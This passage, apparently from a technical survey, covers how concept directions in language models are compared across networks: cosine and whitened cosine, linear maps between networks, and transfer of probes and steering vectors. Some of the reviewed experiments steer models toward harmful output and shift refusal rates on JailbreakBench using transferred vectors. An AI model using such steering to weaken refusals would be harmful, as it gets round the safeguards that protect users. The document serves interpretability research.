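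A few coordinates can produce most of this effect. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied four language models whose activations have 768 coordinates. They split the cosine between the activations u and v of two random tokens into the contribution from each coordinate, uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖ ‖v‖). In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of the average cosine. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The large coordinate therefore adds about 32,400 to an activation's squared length, compared with about 460 from the other 767 combined.

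These coordinates also determined which tokens looked similar. After Timkey and van Schijndel deleted one coordinate from XLNet's final layer, the new cosines explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones. The figure was 4.6% in BERT's next-to-last layer. In GPT-2's final layer, it was 82% after deleting one coordinate but 23% after deleting three. Yet setting the coordinates that dominated the cosine to zero affected the models' predictions less than setting some others to zero. Subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation brought cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity.

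Taking a mean difference removes the shared offset, so these results do not imply that all concept directions in a network look alike. High-variance coordinates are still a problem. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dominant coordinates varied with token position and punctuation. If the positive examples for two unrelated concepts are longer than the negative ones, both mean differences may have a large entry in such a coordinate, which would make their cosine high.

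Averaging activations over a whole text also makes cosine similarity depend on the text's length. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) compares CodeLlama-7B's representations of 164 programming problems across programming languages. Python was unusually similar to the other languages when measured by the cosine of averaged activations, but less similar than usual when measured by CKA, a score based on how each network arranges a set of inputs. The estimated effect of length on similarity also changed sign, from +0.86 to −0.37.

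### Whitened cosine

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation does not remove correlations between coordinates. Whitening does both. It turns each activation h into Σ^(−1/2)h, and so a direction u into Σ^(−1/2)u. The ordinary cosine between two whitened directions is

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u · vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

Suppose Σ = diag(4, 0.25), as in network A, and take the directions (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their dot product is 4 − 1 = 3 and both have squared length 5, so the plain cosine is 0.6. Whitening halves the first coordinate and doubles the second, giving (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their dot product is 1 − 4 = −3 and both still have squared length 5, so the whitened cosine is −0.6. The sign changes because the directions have opposite signs in the second coordinate, and whitening gives that low-variance coordinate more weight.

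If Σ is the within-class covariance, the Fisher discriminants for the two mean differences are Σ⁻¹u and Σ⁻¹v. Among examples with the same label, the covariance between the two discriminants' scores is (Σ⁻¹u)ᵀΣ(Σ⁻¹v) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v, so the whitened cosine is the correlation between those scores. It is negative here, so within a class, an example that scores high on one discriminant tends to score low on the other.

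The whitened cosine survives any invertible linear change of coordinates. If h becomes Ah, then u becomes Au, v becomes Av and Σ becomes AΣAᵀ. The new numerator is

(Au)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Av) = uᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹Σ⁻¹A⁻¹Av = uᵀΣ⁻¹v,

and the terms in the denominator are unchanged for the same reason. The plain dot product becomes uᵀAᵀAv, so the plain cosine generally changes unless A only rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales. For probe weights, which transform in the opposite way to mean differences, the corresponding formula uses Σ in place of Σ⁻¹.

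Even with this invariance, comparing two networks requires a map between them. Networks A and B from the first section are the same network in rotated coordinates, with mean differences (2, 1) and (−1, 2). Whitening each with its own covariance gives (1, 2) and (−2, 1), which are still at right angles. In general, whitening reduces an unknown linear change of coordinates to an unknown rotation, which the researcher still has to find.

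Murphy and Brostow tested this combination on steering vectors transferred between language models. They whitened each model's vectors with a partly smoothed version of that model's covariance, then fitted a rotation. Compared with a rotation alone, this raised a rank correlation for the steering vectors' side effects from 0.72 to 0.77 at 87% of the model's depth and from 0.78 to 0.84 at 53%. Simply deleting the ten most extreme directions did not help.

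### A covariance from the output vocabulary

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) takes the covariance from the matrix that a language model uses to choose its next word, rather than from activations. Each word in the vocabulary has an output vector γ in this matrix, and the model gives the word a probability proportional to exp(hᵀγ), where h is the final activation. As with queries and keys, transforming γ by any invertible matrix and h by its inverse transpose leaves every product hᵀγ unchanged, so training gives no reason to prefer the plain cosine.

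Park and colleagues choose a geometry by appealing to meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if each can change without the other, as gender and language can in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product is one that puts all such pairs at right angles. To find one, they assume that for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept carries no information about the other. This leaves a family of possibilities with d free parameters, from which they take the simplest:

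⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ′.

They acknowledge having no principle for this last choice. The formula applies to directions between output vectors. Using it for directions added to activations would be a mistake, because their theory gives hᵀCov(γ)h′ for those, with no inverse.

In Llama 2 7B, most of the 27 concepts tested were nearly orthogonal to one another under this inner product, but related ones, such as different verb forms, were not. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same orthogonality appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. This is plausible because unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly orthogonal by chance. The steering results are harder to dismiss, because adding the vector for "male to female" raised the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of "King" against "king".

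In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether this geometry helps carry concepts from one language to another within a model. They used 17 models and four language pairs, for a total of 68 combinations. One method fitted a rotation between the two languages' vectors. Another whitened the vectors first, using the covariance of output vectors for words in each language. A control kept the variances of the real covariance but assigned them to random directions.

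Real whitening beat the plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons and the randomised version did so in 51.0%, a difference well within chance (p = 0.95). Acharya and colleagues attribute any benefit to damping high-variance directions in general, but the average gain was negligible (0.0009).

The test does not support using the causal inner product for this task, but it is weak evidence against whitening between networks. Both languages share one model's coordinates, so there may have been little stretching to correct. The whitening formula is also meant for output vectors, so if the vectors being moved were activations, the correct formula under Park and colleagues' theory would use the opposite power of the covariance.

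### Choosing between plain and whitened cosine

Some of the best evidence for whitening comes from tests of social bias, which compare, for example, how close two groups of names are to pleasant and unpleasant words. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, ran ten such tests on seven models, before and after whitening with statistics from 100,000 text samples. More than 30% of the 70 results gained or lost significance, and the measured biases moved in both directions. In GPT-2, the average cosine between random activations fell from 0.997 to nearly zero, though subtracting the mean alone could have achieved most of that fall. In the most anisotropic models, cosines agreed better with standard measures of word similarity after whitening, which is stronger evidence for the method.

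One argument for plain cosine is that it requires no reference data. Another is that it uses the geometry in which the network operates, because normalisation fixes the Euclidean length of an activation and steering adds a vector in the same coordinates. Yao and colleagues accept that these angles are facts about the particular trained model, but argue that researchers must show the angles are stable across training runs before drawing a wider conclusion.

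Whitening can also amplify noise. With n examples per label, it changes the error covariance of the estimated Δμ from 2Σ/n to 2I/n, so the error is equally large in every direction, including the many that carry no information about the concept. The cosine between two independent estimates of the same mean difference is then roughly

D² / (D² + 2d/n), where D² = ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ.

With d = 4,096, n = 500 and D = 4, this value is only 0.49, even if Σ is known exactly. For plain cosine, it is ‖Δμ‖² / (‖Δμ‖² + 2 tr Σ/n). Comparing the two shows that, for a concept along one principal axis, whitening makes the estimates more repeatable if that axis has below-average variance and less repeatable if its variance is above average.

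Acharya and colleagues found that in 13 of 17 models, mean differences lay more along low-variance directions than random vectors did. This would support whitening, but they measured variance across the output vocabulary, which may differ from variance across activations.

In practice Σ is an estimate too, and whitening gives the most weight to the directions whose variance appears smallest. Zhu and colleagues used whitened cosine to compare their safety direction with a direction for correct reasoning, and found negative values in the middle and later layers, with an average size of about 0.13. They estimated the covariance from only 600 activations in 2,048 or 3,584 dimensions, so they had to add a constant λ to its diagonal, as in the regularised discriminant. Most directions had an estimated variance of zero and therefore a weight of 1/λ, whatever their true variance. With λ added, whitening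 also no longer exactly cancels a stretch of the coordinates, which was part of the reason for using it.

The choice of reference text can also change a result. *Meaning Contracts* (2026) ranks kinds of change in a sentence's meaning by how far they move its representation in four models. One finding about the middle of the ranking held in three of the models when the covariance came from separate sentences covering all ten subject areas, but in none when it came from five subject areas and the test sentences came from the other five. The kind of change that moved sentences least stayed the same throughout, and the ranking by plain cosine did not depend on a covariance. A whitened result is more convincing if it holds when the reference text and λ are changed.

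## Fitting a map from one network to another

To compare directions from separately trained networks, a researcher needs a map between their coordinate systems. The usual approach is to run the same inputs through networks A and B and fit a function that predicts B's activation from A's. The function is normally a matrix plus an offset:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b.

M has one row for each coordinate in B and one column for each coordinate in A, so the two networks can have different widths. The researcher can then use M to map a concept's direction from A into B, and either compare the result with B's own direction for that concept or use it in B for reading or steering.

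### Collecting paired activations

To fit a map, the researcher chooses a set of texts, a layer in each network and a rule for pairing activations, and then checks the map on texts left out of the fit. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* follows this procedure for three language models. The fitting texts were 6,400 sentences from Wikipedia articles, each used once in full and once cut to its first half. The paper used another 3,200 texts to choose the regularisation strength.

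That experiment recorded only the activation at the last token of each text, which makes pairing easy. Using every token gives far more data, but two models may split the same text differently. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, match tokens by the position of their last character. They pair each target token with the source token that ends at the same character or, if there is none, with the next source token to end. If the target model splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness" and the source model splits it into "unhapp" and "iness", they pair "un" with "unhapp". The source activation may therefore reflect a few letters that come after the target token.

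With this rule, 4,000 exam questions gave about 1.55 million pairs. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so the held-out set should consist of whole texts that were not used to fit the map.

### Four ways to fit the map

Let C_A be the covariance of A's activations over the fitting texts, and let C_BA be the cross-covariance, the average of (h_B − h̄_B)(h_A − h̄_A)ᵀ, where the bars denote means. Least squares chooses M and b to minimise the average of ‖h_B − M h_A − b‖². The solution is

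M = C_BA C_A⁻¹,

with b set so that the mean of A's activations maps to the mean of B's.

Least squares fits perfectly whenever B's activations are a linear function of A's, however much that function stretches the space. The fit is no worse if A also represents things that B does not. Predicting A from B therefore gives a different result from predicting B from A, as *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) points out.

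The two fitted maps are not inverses of each other. Suppose each network has a single coordinate, with standard deviations s_A and s_B and correlation r. The slope from A to B is r s_B/s_A and the slope from B to A is r s_A/s_B, so a round trip multiplies an activation by r², which is 0.64 when the correlation is 0.8. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, reduce this problem by training both maps together, with a penalty when one fails to undo the other.

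Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖M‖², where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. This changes the solution to

M = C_BA (C_A + λI)⁻¹.

The ridge penalty has the same effect as shrinking A's activations before applying the least-squares map. Along a principal axis with variance s, the shrinkage factor is s/(s + λ), so the penalty mostly affects directions in which A's activations vary little across the fitting texts. It keeps the map stable when C_A is nearly singular, but it makes the result depend on A's coordinates. *Social-JEPA* (2026) recommends dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting. This changes which directions the penalty shrinks most, so anyone reporting a ridge map should say whether they rescaled the coordinates.

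The Procrustes method allows only a rotation or reflection Q. Because Q doesn't change the length of h_A, minimising the squared error is the same as maximising the average dot product between h_B and Qh_A, after subtracting the means. That average is tr(QᵀC_BA). The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes, and another rotation or reflection:

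C_BA = U S Vᵀ.

The trace is largest when Q = UVᵀ, a solution that *Rotate2Think* (2026) credits to Schönemann (1966). The method keeps the two rotations, U and Vᵀ, and drops the stretch, S. If the networks differ in width, Q can match at most as many directions as the narrower network has dimensions. With few examples it can match even fewer, because the cross-covariance of n centred pairs has rank at most n − 1.

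Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) whitens both networks' activations first and then does the same thing. The singular values of C_B^(−1/2) C_BA C_A^(−1/2) are the canonical correlations, which measure how strongly matched directions in the two networks vary together. People usually use CCA to compute similarity scores, but it also gives a map that whitens A's activations, rotates them, and multiplies by C_B^(1/2) to restore B's spread.

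| Method | Differences it removes | Differences it leaves visible |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes, after centring | Shifts, rotations and reflections | Stretching, and variation the networks do not share |
| Least squares, A to B | Shifts and any linear distortion of A | Variation in B that A cannot predict linearly |
| Ridge, A to B | The same, but only partly where A varies little | The same, plus shrinkage caused by the penalty |
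| CCA | Shifts and any invertible linear distortion of either network | Weak correlations between matched directions |

A method that removes more differences is not necessarily better. If it ignores every invertible linear change, all full-rank representations look equivalent once there are more dimensions than examples. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a standard objection to such methods.

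*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) interpolates between CCA and Procrustes by replacing each covariance C in CCA with (1 − α)C + αI, which gives CCA at α = 0 and Procrustes at α = 1. Another variant, SVCCA, discards low-variance directions before applying CCA. It loses CCA's invariance to stretching, because a stretch can change which directions it discards. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), SVCCA gave scores of 0.97 to 0.99 to versions of a network that differed only by such a rescaling, whereas an invariant measure would give 1.

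In Murphy and Brostow's whitening experiment, ridge regression scored only 0.01 higher than whitening combined with a rotation at both depths. Most of ridge's advantage over a pure rotation in that experiment therefore seems to come from rescaling axes.

### Two rules for carrying a direction

A steering direction and a probe need different treatment, because one is a change in an activation and the other is a rule for scoring activations. Suppose steering moves A's activation from h to h + δ. The predicted activation in B moves by

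[M(h + δ) + b] − [Mh + b] = Mδ.

The offset in the forward map cancels for displacements, so the map takes a steering direction δ_A to δ_B = Mδ_A. The same holds for the mean difference, which is a displacement from one average to another.

A probe w_A gives the activation h_A the score w_Aᵀh_A. To use it in B, we have to start from B's activation and estimate what A's would have been. That requires the reverse map, h_A ≈ N h_B + c. Substituting it into the score gives

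w_Aᵀh_A ≈ w_Aᵀ(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw_A)ᵀh_B + w_Aᵀc.

The carried probe is therefore w_B = Nᵀw_A, which applies the transpose of the reverse map to the original probe. The last term adds the same constant to every score, so it does not change AUROC.

If the maps are exact inverses, a carried probe responds to a carried steering direction just as the originals did, because

w_Bᵀδ_B = w_AᵀN M δ_A = w_Aᵀδ_A.

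Murphy and Brostow note that under an invertible change of coordinates, only such pairings are intrinsic to the network.

The two rules agree if the map is a rotation Q. The inverse of Q is Qᵀ, whose transpose is Q, so both kinds of direction are multiplied by the same matrix. A uniform change of scale changes only their lengths.

The forward map and the transposed reverse map give different results when the mapping stretches the space. In the earlier example of doubling every value on network A's first axis, the forward map is diag(2, 1) and the reverse map is diag(0.5, 1). Sending A's mean difference through the forward map and its Fisher discriminant through the transposed reverse map gives exactly the stretched network's own mean difference and discriminant. Sending A's discriminant, (0.5, 4), through the forward map instead gives (1, 4), and AUROC falls from 0.94 to 0.90. Sending A's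 mean difference, (2, 1), through the transposed reverse map gives (1, 1), which has a cosine of only 0.86 with the correct answer, (4, 1).

The mistake can reduce probe performance much more in real models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, probes mapped into Gemma 3 12B with the correct rule reached 86% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes, but those mapped with the steering rule reached at most 17%.

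Chen and colleagues derive both rules by moving a whole sparse autoencoder from one model to another. Its encoder detects features in an activation, and its decoder writes them back. They map B's activation into A, apply A's autoencoder, and map the result back into B. Multiplying out the matrices shows that the encoder's detecting directions go through the reverse map and the decoder's writing directions go through the forward map. The offsets affect only the autoencoder's bias terms.

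### Carrying the concept from A to B

Network B is network A after a quarter turn, (x, y) → (−y, x). Their mean differences are (2, 1) and (−1, 2), and the cosine between the raw vectors is 0. Suppose a researcher who doesn't know about the turn records both networks on neutral text, meaning ordinary text chosen without regard to the concept, and A's activations on it have covariance diag(4, 0.25). Since h_B = Qh_A for every input, the cross-covariance is

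C_BA = Q diag(4, 0.25), where Q has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0).

This is already a singular value decomposition, with U = Q, S = diag(4, 0.25) and V = I. Procrustes returns UVᵀ = Q, the exact quarter turn. Q maps A's mean difference to (−1, 2), which raises its cosine with B's mean difference from 0 to 1. Plain least squares also recovers Q here, because B can be predicted exactly from A.

Ridge regression with λ = 1 gives a different answer. It shrinks A's first axis by 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 and its second by 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2 before turning the result. The mean difference (2, 1) becomes (1.6, 0.2) and then (−0.2, 1.6). Its cosine with (−1, 2) is

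(0.2 + 3.2) / (1.61 × 2.24) ≈ 0.94.

The networks are identical apart from a rotation, so the penalty alone causes the 0.06 shortfall from 1. A researcher who took 0.94 as a measurement of the networks would wrongly conclude that they represent the concept slightly differently.

The held-out check would not reveal this problem. The map shrinks one of the two coordinates by four-fifths, but its explained variance (R²) is still 0.92, because the average squared error is only 0.16 along each axis, or 0.32 in total, out of a variance of 4.25. R² mostly reflects the directions with high variance, and a concept may lie largely outside them. It is therefore worth comparing the ridge and Procrustes maps and checking how much the carried direction changes with λ.

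### Choosing the text

Fitting the map on the examples that define the concept can produce perfect agreement between networks that have almost nothing in common.

Suppose A and B both separate true statements from false ones, but all their other variation is unrelated. If half of the examples are true, the cross-covariance on those examples is

C_BA = ¼ Δμ_B Δμ_Aᵀ.

This matrix maps every vector to a multiple of Δμ_B. Least squares therefore maps Δμ_A to a positive multiple of Δμ_B, and the cosine is exactly 1, even with unlimited data. The networks share only the label, and the map has learned to match it. The cosine is even less informative when there are fewer examples than dimensions, because a map that fits every example exactly must also map Δμ_A to Δμ_B.

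Fitting the map on neutral text bases the correspondence on everything else the networks represent. If the map also takes the concept's direction in one network to the concept's direction in the other, that is evidence that the networks arrange their representations in a similar way, because the fit did not use the concept labels.

Training the map on a task's labels is even riskier. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) joined the first half of one image classifier to the second half of another with a linear map plus an offset. They fitted the map either to make the combined network classify correctly or to reproduce the second network's activations. As a sanity check, they also joined layers within one network, where every layer should be most similar to itself. Maps fitted to activations always passed this check, while maps fitted to labels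 passed for 64% of layers in one architecture and 24% in another. They attribute the failures to maps that produce the right answers by creating activations unlike any the receiving layers normally get.

Neutral text has the opposite weakness. It may hardly vary in the direction of the concept. In the example above, if the neutral text gave A's second axis a variance of 0.01 instead of 0.25, the same ridge penalty would shrink that axis almost to nothing, and the cosine between the carried and true mean differences would drop from 0.94 to 0.90, even though the networks had not changed. For the same networks, text that varied equally along both axes would give a cosine of 1.

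Real maps also fit the concept's examples less well than neutral text. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, R² was 0.48 to 0.70 on held-out neutral text, 0.23 to 0.47 on the sentiment data (Yelp reviews of businesses), and 0.13 to 0.26 on the truthfulness data. A poor match between the carried and native directions may therefore result from the map's poor fit.

Gorbett and Jana tested how the text used to fit a linear map affects accuracy in sorting questions by the type of answer they need. They trained a classifier on text embeddings (one vector per text) from an OpenAI model, then gave it embeddings from a Qwen model converted by the map. Accuracy was 95.6% with a map fitted on the task's own training questions, but 58.4% with one fitted on Wikipedia and film reviews. Adding 128 of the task's questions to the general text raised accuracy to 83.6%, hardly better than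 the 82.8% reached by a new classifier trained on those 128 alone. Using general text reduced accuracy less for sorting news stories by topic, from 91.9% to 79.7%.

Gorbett and Jana conclude that the relationship between two models' outputs is largely independent of the task. The question-sorting result is hard to reconcile with this, although the label matching described above may have inflated the 95.6%. A reasonable compromise is to fit the map on unlabelled text of the same kind as the concept's examples, such as other statements of fact. If only labelled examples are available, subtracting each label's mean before fitting keeps the difference between labels out of the map, which can then be tested on separate examples.

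### Choosing the layers

Two networks may compute the same thing at different depths, so a good map between the wrong layers can still make a shared concept look absent. The simplest approach is to pair layers at the same relative depth. If the networks have L and L′ layers, numbered from 0, layer i goes with the layer j for which j/(L′ − 1) is closest to i/(L − 1). Another option is to pair layers by counting back from the output. For networks with 32 and 48 layers, relative depth pairs layer 14 of the smaller network with layer 21 of the larger one, while counting back pairs it with layer 30. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), a method for passing internal states between language models, counts back from the output because this worked slightly better in its experiments.

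Another way to pair layers is to compare their activations. Chen and colleagues fix a layer in the smaller model and choose the layer in the larger model that has the highest SVCCA score with it. For two Pythia models, this method matched a layer halfway through the smaller model with one a third of the way through the larger.

Similarity scores do not always identify corresponding layers. Balogh and Jelasity trained ten copies of each of two image classifiers from different seeds, then looked for the layer in one copy that best matched a given layer in another. For the convolutional network, the best match by CKA was the layer in the same position 96% of the time, and the best match by the error of a least-squares map was that layer 93% of the time. For the transformer, the figures were 35% and 25%. A wrong match may do little harm if neighbouring layers are similar, but having the best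 score does not prove that two layers do the same job.

A layer in one network may have no single matching layer in the other. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) predicted each target layer from a learned weighted mixture of source layers, across 42 ordered pairs of language models. The real activation nearest to each prediction came from the same prompt 81% to 85% of the time, depending on the models' relative sizes. In an otherwise identical system that paired layers by relative depth, the figure was 69% to 76%. The learned weights were concentrated around the same relative depth but spread over several neighbouring layers.

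This map fits better but is harder to use for comparing directions. Its weights change with the input and it includes a nonlinear step, so there is no fixed matrix M to apply to a mean difference.

Gorbett and Jana go further and claim that linear maps between models work only in the last one or two layers. They fitted maps between Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B at several depths, then fed the mapped activations into the target model's output layer to generate answers. Accuracy was 0% for maps between middle layers. But the output layer is trained to read final activations, and it might fail just as badly on the target's own middle layers. The test shows that middle-layer activations need more processing before they can be turned into words, but it does not rule out a linear map between them. The probes carried into Gemma used layers a little under halfway through each model, and they are direct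 evidence that useful maps exist at that depth.

No pairing rule is clearly best, so a researcher can try several and choose the one that gives the best fit on held-out neutral text. Choosing the pair with the highest concept cosine would bias the comparison towards agreement.

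## How well concept directions transfer between networks

To test whether a concept direction transfers from network A to network B, researchers map it into B and check whether it still works there. As a probe, it should score B's examples correctly, and as a steering vector, it should change B's behaviour in the intended way. Researchers usually compare it with B's native direction, which is computed from B's own labelled activations. They report some success in most experiments, but what this shows about the networks depends heavily on which text they used to fit the map and whether they tested probing or steering.

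### When the map has seen the concept

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors between three chat models: Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For seven concepts, such as corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), the steering vector was a mean difference computed from two-choice questions. For harmfulness, fairness, happiness and fear, it was the first principal component of the paired differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. They fitted the map between models by least squares, without an offset.

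The main experiment used the same contrasting texts to define the concept and to fit the map. Vectors carried over from another model worked almost exactly as well as a model's own. Llama 2 gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 63.8% without steering, 91.2% with its own vector, and 91.4% with the vector from either of the other models.

Such close agreement is weak evidence that the networks are alike because, as the previous section explained, a map fitted on the concept's own examples can turn A's vector into B's regardless of how similar the networks are.

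A second experiment is more informative because it used a map fitted on texts for a different concept. The table shows the percentage of harmful outputs after steering towards harmfulness. Cells with two figures give one for each possible source model.

| Target model | No steering | Native vector | Carried, map fitted on harmfulness texts | Carried, map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
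| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 96 | 96, 96 | 94, 36 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0 | 88 | 90, 88 | 42, 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 100 | 96, 98 | 38, 64 |

Changing the texts used to fit the map lowers the average for carried vectors from 94% to 51%. That is still far above the unsteered rate, so the map transfers some information about harmfulness even though it was fitted without examples of it. Huang and colleagues conclude that different concepts share the same linear transformation between two models, but the loss of nearly half the effect suggests that they share it only in part.

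The controls used a random matrix or no map. On the two-choice questions, both controls tended to push the probability of the target answer towards 50%, which is also what a model would give if the intervention had left it unable to tell the answers apart. The controls show that the map matters, but they don't compare a vector carried over by the map with a random vector that disrupts the model equally.

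The same doubt applies to a result about model size. The harmfulness vector from Qwen2 0.5B made that model produce harmful output at most 54% of the time, but when mapped into Qwen2 7B, it made the larger model do so at least 86% of the time. Huang and colleagues present this as a weak model's vector controlling a strong one. But they fitted the map on the larger model's activations for the harmfulness texts, so much of the mapped vector may have come from the larger model's own harmfulness direction.

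### Models from one family

Transfer should be easiest between models of different sizes from the same developer, which usually share a tokenizer and much of their training data. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a least-squares map from one such model's output vectors, which it uses to choose the next token, to another's. They used the vectors of 100,000 tokens and ran no text through either model. They then applied the map to steering vectors from the hidden layers, and report that vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters can steer the 8-billion-parameter model.

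This result is surprising because activations should follow the inverse transpose of a map between output vectors, not the map itself. The two are nearly the same, apart from scale, only if the map is close to a rotation. Successful steering therefore suggests either that these models differ by little more than a rotation or that steering tolerates a lot of distortion. The method also assumes that a relation between output vectors holds in earlier layers.

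Chen and colleagues fit their paired maps on activations from general internet text. They trained a probe on Pythia-70m, mapped activations from Pythia-160m into the smaller model's activation space, and applied the probe to the mapped activations. The probe's average accuracy over eight classification tasks was similar to that of a probe trained on Pythia-160m.

Steering gave less consistent results. Directions for answering in various European languages were computed for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and tested on 163 prompts that did not ask for any particular language. Transferred vectors worked on average, but for some languages they did about as well as vectors computed in the model itself, while for others they hardly worked at all. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than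 those for language.

The map may be part of the problem. To test this, Chen and colleagues ran text through the first part of one model, mapped the activations into a second model and used that model to finish the prediction. The table gives the average prediction error (cross-entropy loss, where lower is better).

| Models | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Start in smaller, finish in larger |
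|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |

For GPT-2, the combined model does about as well as the smaller model alone. For Gemma 2, the combined model does much worse than either model alone, so some of the language steering failures may come from a poor map rather than differences in how the models represent those languages.

Chen and colleagues found a similar split when they moved the features of a sparse autoencoder from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. Features that respond to the form of a sentence, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while those that respond to meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly. The researchers suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions for more specific meanings. A linear map from a smaller model could not supply these meanings, because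 its output spans no more dimensions than the smaller model's activations.

### Models from different families

In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) ran the same 300 prompts, called anchors, through every model. For each model, they subtracted its average activation from the anchor activations and scaled the results to length 1. Any activation or direction can then be described by its cosines with these 300 vectors. The list of cosines has the same length whatever the model's width, and rotating the model's coordinates does not change it, so Kim and Han did not need to fit a matrix for each pair of models.

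Kim and Han compared models from five families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Phi-4 and Gemma 2. For each of ten concepts, including refusal, sentiment and toxicity, they computed a mean difference from 100 pairs of prompts. In the shared coordinates, mean differences for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 among the first four families, but only 0.19 between Gemma and the others. The 0.79 is probably somewhat too high, because they chose each model's layer to maximise this agreement.

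The reading test used logistic probes trained on the shared coordinates of four models and applied to the fifth, without using any of its labels. Mean AUROC was 0.95 when the fifth model came from one of the four families that agreed, and 0.74 when it was Gemma. A harder test was to identify which of the ten concepts a prompt belonged to. Accuracy was 0.83 for the four families and 0.16 for Gemma, compared with 0.10 for guessing.

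Some of these scores may be high because the examples were easy to tell apart. For four concepts, the positive and negative examples came from different benchmarks. For example, the toxicity test contrasted toxic online comments with news articles, so a probe could succeed by recognising the type of text rather than toxicity. Across the four families, these concepts had an average AUROC of about 0.98, compared with 0.92 for the six concepts whose examples came from a single benchmark. The lowest score was 0.77, for telling anger from joy. The refusal probe dropped from 0.95 to 0.81 on a new benchmark, JailbreakBench, although it scored 0.96 on another, XSTest. Probes clearly transfer between families, but 0.95 is probably too optimistic for more closely matched examples.

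Kim and Han averaged the mean differences of four source models, converted the result into Mistral's coordinates, and used it to steer Mistral. They pushed its activations along this direction and then equally far the opposite way. The refusal rate differed between the two pushes by 22 percentage points on the original test set, 43 on JailbreakBench and 46 on XSTest, while random directions had little effect. Because these figures are differences between opposite pushes, the change from normal behaviour is smaller. Steering on social bias gave erratic results, but so did steering with Mistral's own vectors.

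The conversion back to a model's own coordinates distorts the direction. If Â is the matrix whose rows are the scaled anchor activations, a direction v has shared coordinates Âv (apart from scale), and the conversion multiplies these by Âᵀ. Even within a single network, the result is ÂᵀÂv rather than v, which stretches v along the directions in which the anchors vary most. For example, if the anchors in network A had covariance diag(4, 0.25), and we ignore the scaling to length 1, the mean difference (2, 1) would become a multiple of (8, 0.25), which has a cosine of 0.91 with the original. The distortion would be worse in a model where a few directions have most of the variance.

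### Reading and steering favour different directions

Each of these experiments uses different directions, models or data for reading and steering, so none compares the two on equal terms. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (November 2026) makes that comparison within and between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The main concepts were truthfulness, using true and false answers to 817 questions, and sentiment, using 2,000 Yelp reviews.

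Within each model, the researchers tested the λ family of directions between the Fisher discriminant and the mean difference. They adjusted the steering strength of each direction until it changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, so that no direction would appear better simply because it disturbed the model more. They measured steering towards truthfulness by how far the true answer's log-probability rose relative to the best false answer's. For sentiment, they measured the change in the odds of positive words against negative ones.

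Reading worked best when λ was one to three times the average within-class variance per dimension, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best much nearer the mean difference, with λ between 10 and 316 times the average variance. The best directions for reading and steering differed in this way in all six combinations of model and concept, and in 59 of 60 cases when the researchers repeated the test at ten depths.

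For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the mean difference, Δμ. Much of this gap can be explained by assuming that only the part of a push along Δμ affects the behaviour. The directions near the best probes had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, and they could be applied only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strongly as Δμ before reaching the limit on side effects. Multiplying the cosine by the extra strength predicts 33% to 38% of Δμ's effect for truthfulness, which is fairly close to the measured values in Llama and Qwen but well below Gemma's 64%.

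It is less clear whether any direction steers better than the mean difference. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had 27% to 56% more effect. But the probe used long review extracts, while the steering prompts contained only their first 24 words and a closing phrase. When both used the same texts, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. The best direction for reading sentiment still differed from the best direction for steering it.

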